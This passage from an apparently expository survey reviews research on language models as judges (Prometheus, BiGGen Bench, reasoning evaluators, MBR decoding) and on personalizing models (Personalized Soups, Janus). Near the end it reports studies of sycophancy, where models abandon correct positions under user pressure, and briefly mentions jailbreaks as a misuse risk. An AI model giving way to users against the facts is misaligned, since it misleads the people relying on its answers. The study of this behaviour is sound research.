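Retraining Prometheus 2 on 50,490 grades that GPT-4 had given to 66 of the models helped more, raising the correlation to 0.577, or 0.607 with repeated grading. The retrained judge had probably seen GPT-4's grades for many of the responses in the human comparison, because the team's list of training data includes three of the four models whose responses people graded, although the team described those responses as new to the judge. The result on FLASK is better evidence because the retraining used no FLASK data. The judge's correlation with people on FLASK rose from 0.555 to 0.649, close to GPT-4's 0.679.

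### GPT-4 as item writer and grader

GPT-4 wrote half of the items, helped select the human graders and then graded the responses. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, GPT-4 models received the four highest average scores, and Claude 3 Opus came fifth. The GPT-4 models may have been the best at the time, but a judge can also favour responses that resemble its own, and reference answers written by GPT-4 could add to that advantage.

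Kim and colleagues used five judges partly to reduce this bias. But two were versions of GPT-4 and two were Prometheus models trained on GPT-4's output, so only Claude 3 Opus was reasonably independent. Comparing each model's results on the hand-written and generated items would help show how much GPT-4's role in writing the generated ones mattered.

### Grading students' writing

These tests all use text written by models. *Can Language Models Evaluate Human Written Text?* (Kim and Kim, 2024) instead tests GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of 100 texts that 32 Korean students wrote between the ages of 11 and 19. The model graded each text on five criteria, and the students then decided whether the grades and feedback on their own work were reasonable. Seungyoon Kim, a high school student, had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with Seungone Kim advising.

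They accepted 93% of the judgments on fluency and 87% on grammar, but only 77% on relevance, where they mostly found the judge's scores too high. Acceptance also varied by type of writing, from 95% for descriptive essays to 36% for argumentative essays and 20% for diaries. One reason was that the judge gave lower coherence and consistency scores for informal language, which should not affect either score.

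This is weak evidence of accuracy, because no teacher graded the texts, students are not neutral about their own marks, and there were only five diaries. The high figure for fluency is also weak evidence, because the judge gave 72 of the 100 texts a 3, and few students would call a middling grade unreasonable.

### Spending more computation on grading

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, offered another way to improve judges. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), which Kim co-led, tested them without any training in grading. In outcome evaluation, the model reasons about a whole answer and then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The score is the probability it gives to 1 rather than 0. In process evaluation, it does this separately for each step, with the earlier steps as context. The two scores can also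 be averaged:

$$s = 0.5\,s_{outcome} + 0.5\,s_{process}$$

The team first used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms.

| Evaluator model | One pass over the solution | Majority of eight passes | Each step separately | Each step, with majority votes |
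|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Solutions average between seven and eight steps, so the two middle columns use about the same amount of computation, and checking each step gave the better results. The best result also beat the 78.3 scored by a 72B reward model. Reward models are trained to output scores directly, and this one scores each step of a maths solution.

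The paper reports that accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text the judge writes while thinking. This is true of these averages but not of every subset. On the easiest problems, checking each step lowered the 32B DeepSeek model's score from 83.9 to 80.3. A stronger judge helped more than extra checking, as OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without the step-by-step method.

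A better judge can also improve a model's answers by choosing the best of several attempts. The team had three models answer problems from seven maths, science and coding tests. A single attempt scored 38.2 on average. The best reward model, choosing from 64 attempts, raised this to 50.6. The 32B DeepSeek judge, combining outcome and process scores, reached 52.0 with eight attempts and a similar amount of computation. Prometheus 2 8x7B reached 41.9 with eight attempts.

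The lead over the best reward model is therefore 1.4 points, much less than the 4.30 to 6.63% given in the paper's introduction. Even this lead may not be reliable, since the paper's 96% interval for the reasoning judge with eight attempts runs from 47.6 to 55.6. Still, the result shows that grading a few attempts carefully can work about as well as grading many quickly. The method also did well on questions in economics, engineering and law, but these too had answers that could be checked. Whether longer reasoning helps with theory of mind or essays is still unknown.

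### Using other answers as references

Prometheus grades much better with a reference answer, but a chatbot answering a new question has none. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, with Kim as fourth author, got around this by using the model's other answers. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the model generates several answers to the same question. The judge scores each one using every other answer in turn as the reference, and the highest average wins:

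$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

Here $u(y, y_j)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ with $y_j$ as the reference. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and the judge scores each with the other two as references. A scores 4 and 4, B scores 4 and 2, and C scores 3 and 2. The averages are 4, 3 and 2.5, so the method picks A.

Wu and colleagues generated 30 answers per question from each of five Llama models and used the 7B Prometheus 2 as the judge. The table shows the average gain over the models' ordinary output on two sets of chat prompts, with GPT-4o scoring the chosen answers.

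| Way of choosing the answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, points) | MT Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, no reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| ROUGE, other answers as references | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| Prometheus 2, other answers as references | +3.62 | +0.28 |

With this method, Llama-2 13B reached a win rate of 23.4% on AlpacaEval, slightly above the ordinary 70B model's 22.8%. Imperfect references can still be useful, but the method favours answers that agree with each other, so if most of them share a mistake, it will tend to pick one that contains it. This may partly explain why the gains were larger in writing than in maths and coding.

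The method also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 30 answers with one another requires 870 gradings per question, although the benefit levelled off at around 20 answers. To avoid this computation, Wu and colleagues trained models on the answers that the method selected. Llama-2 13B then scored 7.1 points higher on AlpacaEval than before this training, while generating only one answer per question.

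### Checklists and the effect of a judge's design

RefineBench, an ICLR 2026 benchmark that Kim co-wrote, replaces scores from 1 to 5 with checklists. For the maths problem above, a checklist might include "shows that all three numbers are even", "reduces 560 to 35" and "gives 960". Unlike a score of 3, a failed item shows what went wrong. Checklists also remove the need to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. But someone still has to choose and weight the items, and the judge can still get a yes-or-no question wrong.

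In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (October 2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on how researchers set it up. They tested ten recent reasoning models with different prompts on two kinds of task. In one, the models rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, using four different numerical scales. In the other, the models decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, given the right answer to each.

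On the rating tasks, the judges' average scores differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a 7-point scale. But changing the scale alone could shift the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from -3 to 3, probably because judges treated 0 as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Longer prompts with examples reduced the problem.

The judges were right 96.5% of the time on the correctness task, but this figure is somewhat circular because the researchers treated a verdict as true whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it, which covered 553 of the 600 items. The kinds of errors varied more than the accuracy. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt. Switching models could change this share by up to 56.1 percentage points.

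Reducing the models' reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency. This seems to conflict with the ProcessBench results, but finding the first mistake in a proof without a known solution can take much more thought than comparing an answer with one.

The choice of model mattered most overall, but no model was consistently the best judge. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first of ten in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore recommend combining two or three different models. Averaging three judges brought the ratings 35 to 37% closer to people's. BiGGen Bench gained much less from its majority vote, in which four of the five judges were GPT-4 models or had learned from one.

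## Personalized Soups and Janus: fitting a model to individual preferences

A seven-year-old and a physicist would choose different explanations of why the sky is blue, and neither would be wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, doesn't account for such differences. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to get high scores from that model.

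The reward model gives each answer a single score $r$, and its training makes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

match the share of people who chose A. If 60 people out of 100 choose A, the best fit is a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A chatbot trained to score highly then learns to give all 100 people answer A. The other 40 choices only make the lead smaller, just as careless mistakes by the annotators would.

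Training a separate chatbot for each person would avoid this, but would require a new set of comparisons and a new training run for every user. Kim co-wrote two papers that look for a method that requires less data and training. Joel Jang led *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), with Kim as second author. Seongyun Lee and Sue Hyun Park led *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Janus model. Kim was the third of its four authors.

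### Personalized Soups: one model per preference

Jang and colleagues split preferences into three dimensions, each with two opposed options. An answer could be suited to an elementary school student or only to a PhD student in the field, concise or very thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one version of Tulu-7B, an open chat model, for each of the six options. GPT-4, instead of human annotators, compared answers on one option at a time.

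The team then combined the models by weight merging, as in Prometheus 2. For a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the merged model is

$$\theta = w_1\theta_{simple} + w_2\theta_{concise} + w_3\theta_{friendly}, \quad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

where each $\theta$ holds one model's parameters and each $w$ sets how much that preference counts. This takes no further training. With $n$ two-way dimensions, $2n$ models cover $2^n$ combinations, so six models cover eight combinations and 20 models would cover 1,024.

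The team compared this method with five others:

- the original Tulu-7B, with no information about preferences
- ordinary RLHF, with GPT-4 choosing the generally better answer
- prompting, which adds the preferences to the request without any training
- multitask training, in which one model imitates answers that GPT-4 had picked for each of the six options
- prompted reinforcement learning, in which one model practises on all eight combinations, with the preferences in the prompt and the average of three reward scores as its goal

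The test used 50 open-ended prompts. A judge compared two answers on each of the user's three preferences, and the answer that won on more of them won overall. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, leaving out ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Prompting | 51.7% | 44.7% |
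| Multitask training | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

Merging ranked first with GPT-4 as judge and second with the 24 crowd workers. In direct comparisons with prompted reinforcement learning, the merged model won 174 to 154 when GPT-4 judged and lost 86 to 67 when the crowd workers did. Both differences could be due to chance.

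Several of the human evaluation figures also don't match the win and loss counts in the paper's appendix. Recalculated from those counts, the figures are 57.5% for multitask training, 57.2% for prompted reinforcement learning and 54.2% for merging. The team also used the 50 test prompts to choose which saved version of each reinforcement-learning model to evaluate, which may have helped those models. The results support the modest claim that merging is competitive with training one model on everything.

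Personalization had a cost too. When GPT-4 judged which answers were better in general, ordinary RLHF did best and prompting did clearly worst.

The main argument for merging is that it makes adding preferences later easier. Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style options, making 16 combinations. Merging required training two new models, whereas they retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties, but this test had no human judges.

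Later researchers kept the merging but changed its inputs. *Bone Soups* (2025) shows that merging models trained on one reward each does not reliably come close to the best possible model, and proposes training each on a mixture of rewards before merging. Personalized Soups requires users to say what they want, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates a person's merging weights from their choices between pairs of answers. *MAPES* (2026) still trains one expert per value, but its merging rule keeps only the parameter changes that move an expert towards its own value.

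The efficiency argument assumes that a prompted model must be trained on every combination of preferences, but Jang and colleagues did not test a model trained on only some of them. Janus depends on a prompted model being able to handle preferences that were not in its training data.

### Janus: putting the preference in the system message

A system message is text placed before the user's request that tells the model how to behave. Developers of open models often trained them with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Lee and colleagues suspected that this made the models handle unusual system messages badly, so they built a dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, to fix the problem.

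They started from four broad dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They then wrote 107 specific values within these dimensions by hand, such as "bullet points" or "express uncertainty". GPT-4 Turbo used these values as examples when it generated new ones to suit each instruction.

One instruction in the dataset asks for help with a Python function that tells which of two strings is longer. For this, GPT-4 Turbo chose one value per dimension:

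| Dimension | Value |
|---|---|
| Style | Focuses on code |
| Background knowledge | Reader understands basic programming |
| Informativeness | Offers several variations |
| Harmlessness | Follows coding ethics |

GPT-4 Turbo turned the four values into a system message about being a Python mentor, then wrote an answer to match. The answer gives a one-line function that returns true or false, followed by a longer version that reports the result in words. It repeated the process until the instruction had three system messages with matching answers. Another message might call for a plain explanation for someone who has never programmed. In total, 65,653 instructions produced 196,956 system messages, each with its own answer.

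The team trained Mistral 7B on this data to make Janus. Users can describe a new preference to Janus in words, without any more training or model merging.

### How well Janus did

To test Janus, the team took 315 instructions from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new system messages for each. They removed 24 poor items, and the remaining 921 make up Multifaceted Bench. Each item has a reference answer and four score rubrics, one per dimension, much like the item-specific rubrics in BiGGen Bench.

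Human judges compared Janus with three other models on 315 of the items. Janus won or tied 75.2% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4. Ties counted only if both answers were good. These ties would also count towards GPT-4's rate against Janus, so 66.4% does not mean that Janus won two comparisons for every one it lost.

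GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers to all 921 items from 1 to 5. Janus averaged 4.17, compared with 3.93 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 4.39 for the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. It is unclear whether Janus outscored GPT-4-0613, whose score is 4.10 in one of the paper's tables and 4.27 in another.

The best evidence for the method comes from training the same model on different versions of the data.

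| Training data | Multifaceted Bench (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no system message | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generally helpful answers, generic system message | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| Varied answers, no system message | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied answers, varied system messages (Janus) | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Varied answers account for a little under half of the gain over the first row, and stating the preference accounts for the rest. A generic system message didn't help on Multifaceted Bench, so the benefit came from the messages' content. Having three contrasting messages per instruction mattered much less, since a version trained on one per instruction, a third of the data, still averaged 4.14.

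Janus also improved at ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, its win rate, corrected for answer length, was 26.9%, compared with 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### Whose preferences these are

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferences in both the training data and the test. The human judges were Korean undergraduates aged 20 to 24, who compared the answers using rubrics and reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo had also written. They were not asked which answer they liked. The results therefore show that Janus follows written descriptions of preferences well, but not that people who hold such preferences would be satisfied. Training on invented preferences may still help real users, as *FSPO* (2025) argues for a different method, but Lee and colleagues did not test this with Janus.

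Even as a test of following descriptions, the benchmark has flaws. Nine annotators found that 23.7% of the reference answers responded to the instruction but not to the system message, and they judged 22.8% of the rubrics inadequate. The team removed only 24 items, so most of these problems remained.

GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the answers Janus was trained on and graded Janus's output, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. The comparisons by human judges only partly address this concern, because the judges saw GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers.

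Janus may also have benefited from length, since its answers were longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. One test question was whether opening the curtains caused sunlight to fill a room or the other way round, and the system message called for a physics tutor. GPT-4-0613 explained it in a short paragraph, while Janus wrote several and digressed on cotton and silk. Lee and colleagues replied that Janus had learned to write longer answers from its training answers, and that it still beat Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlpacaEval after correcting for length. That is a fair reply for general helpfulness, but they did not correct for length on Multifaceted Bench.

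Janus's score on Multifaceted Bench fell only slightly when the team removed the system messages. They saw this as a sign of robustness, but an answer written without knowing the user's preference should do badly on a rubric about that preference. The small drop suggests that the rubrics mostly measure general quality, or that Janus's long answers happen to satisfy many preferences. Janus did vary its wording between system messages more than Mistral 7B Instruct or GPT-4 Turbo did, but differently worded answers could still miss what the user wanted. Grading each answer against another user's rubric would have been a better check.

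One experiment did use data from people, comparing the models' answers to opinion and personality questions with those of people in the United States and Japan. Janus and Mistral 7B Instruct were trained from the same starting model. Training moved both away from the human answers, but it moved Janus only about half as far.

Lee and colleagues concede that they could not have people check the whole dataset, and that Janus can't work out preferences from earlier conversations. They also warn that a model which follows any system message may be easier to misuse, for example through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). They included a harmlessness value in every system message in the training data, and a safety classifier rated 99.2% of the data safe. Janus also produced less toxic text than Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on a standard test. But these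 checks provide little evidence about deliberate misuse, because someone trying to misuse the model would write a system message without the harmlessness value.

### An outside test of Janus

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested whether a stated preference makes models less accurate. They gave Janus and other models about 7,200 multiple-choice questions and stated a preference, such as one for concise answers, in the system message. They then looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without the preference.

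Janus did worst overall. In 34% of these cases it either got the answer wrong or ignored the preference, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1. It ignored the preference in 16% of cases, while most of the other models, including Mistral 7B Instruct, did so in 10% or fewer. This is surprising because Janus was trained to follow preferences. Adding irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for vegan skincare, raised Janus's rate of wrong answers by 20% but made little difference to the other models' rates.

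The test differed greatly from Janus's training data, which consisted mostly of open-ended requests with a paragraph-long system message. Another limitation is that GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers followed the preferences, although its judgments agreed closely with people's. Still, a user might realistically combine a short preference with a factual question, so the result casts doubt on how far Janus's training generalizes.

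Okite and colleagues had more success when they had a model answer first without seeing the preference, then edit its answer to fit. For Llama 3 70B, this cut the share of correct answers that turned wrong from 5.6% to about 1%.

### Serving a preference without giving way on facts

A request for a friendly answer should change a model's wording but not the facts it states. Style preferences can affect the facts too, even when the user makes no factual claim. When Jang and colleagues asked their merged models whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, most called it a fruit, but the one merged for simple, concise and sassy answers said it was neither.

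Sycophancy is a different failure, in which a model goes along with a user's view when it shouldn't. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025, with Kim as third author) introduced the SYCON Bench test for this. It has 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100, the model defends an assigned position in a debate while the user keeps disagreeing. In 200, the user's questions assume a stereotype, and in the other 200 they assume something false. GPT-4o judges when the model first gives way and, in the debates, how often it changes sides.

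The paper tested 17 models and concluded that alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, amplifies sycophancy. It based this conclusion on six pairs of models from before and after tuning. In debates, five of the six tuned models were less likely to hold their position after the first objection. Qwen2.5 7B held its position in 71% of debates before tuning and 15% after, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 94% to 45%, but the other three that declined fell by only one to five points. Five of the six tuned models also gave way sooner on stereotypes. Results on false assumptions, the only one of the three settings about facts, showed no clear trend.

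Larger models and reasoning models usually kept their positions longer, and changing the prompt could have the same effect. Qwen2.5 7B kept its debating position for an average of 0.83 turns with the standard prompt and 4.02 turns when told to reason as a person called Andrew. Instructions given in advance can therefore make a model firmer as well as more accommodating.

Researchers still use SYCON Bench, for example in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), but *FIGS* (2026) points out a serious limitation. The user in the benchmark never offers a valid reason to change position, so the test can't distinguish a model that resists pressure without good reasons from one that would never change its position.

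Janus was not among the 17 models, so these results are only indirect evidence about it. Its training also differed from ordinary alignment tuning in ways that could shift its results in either direction. The hand-written values behind its data include both "agreeable" and "correct mistakes".
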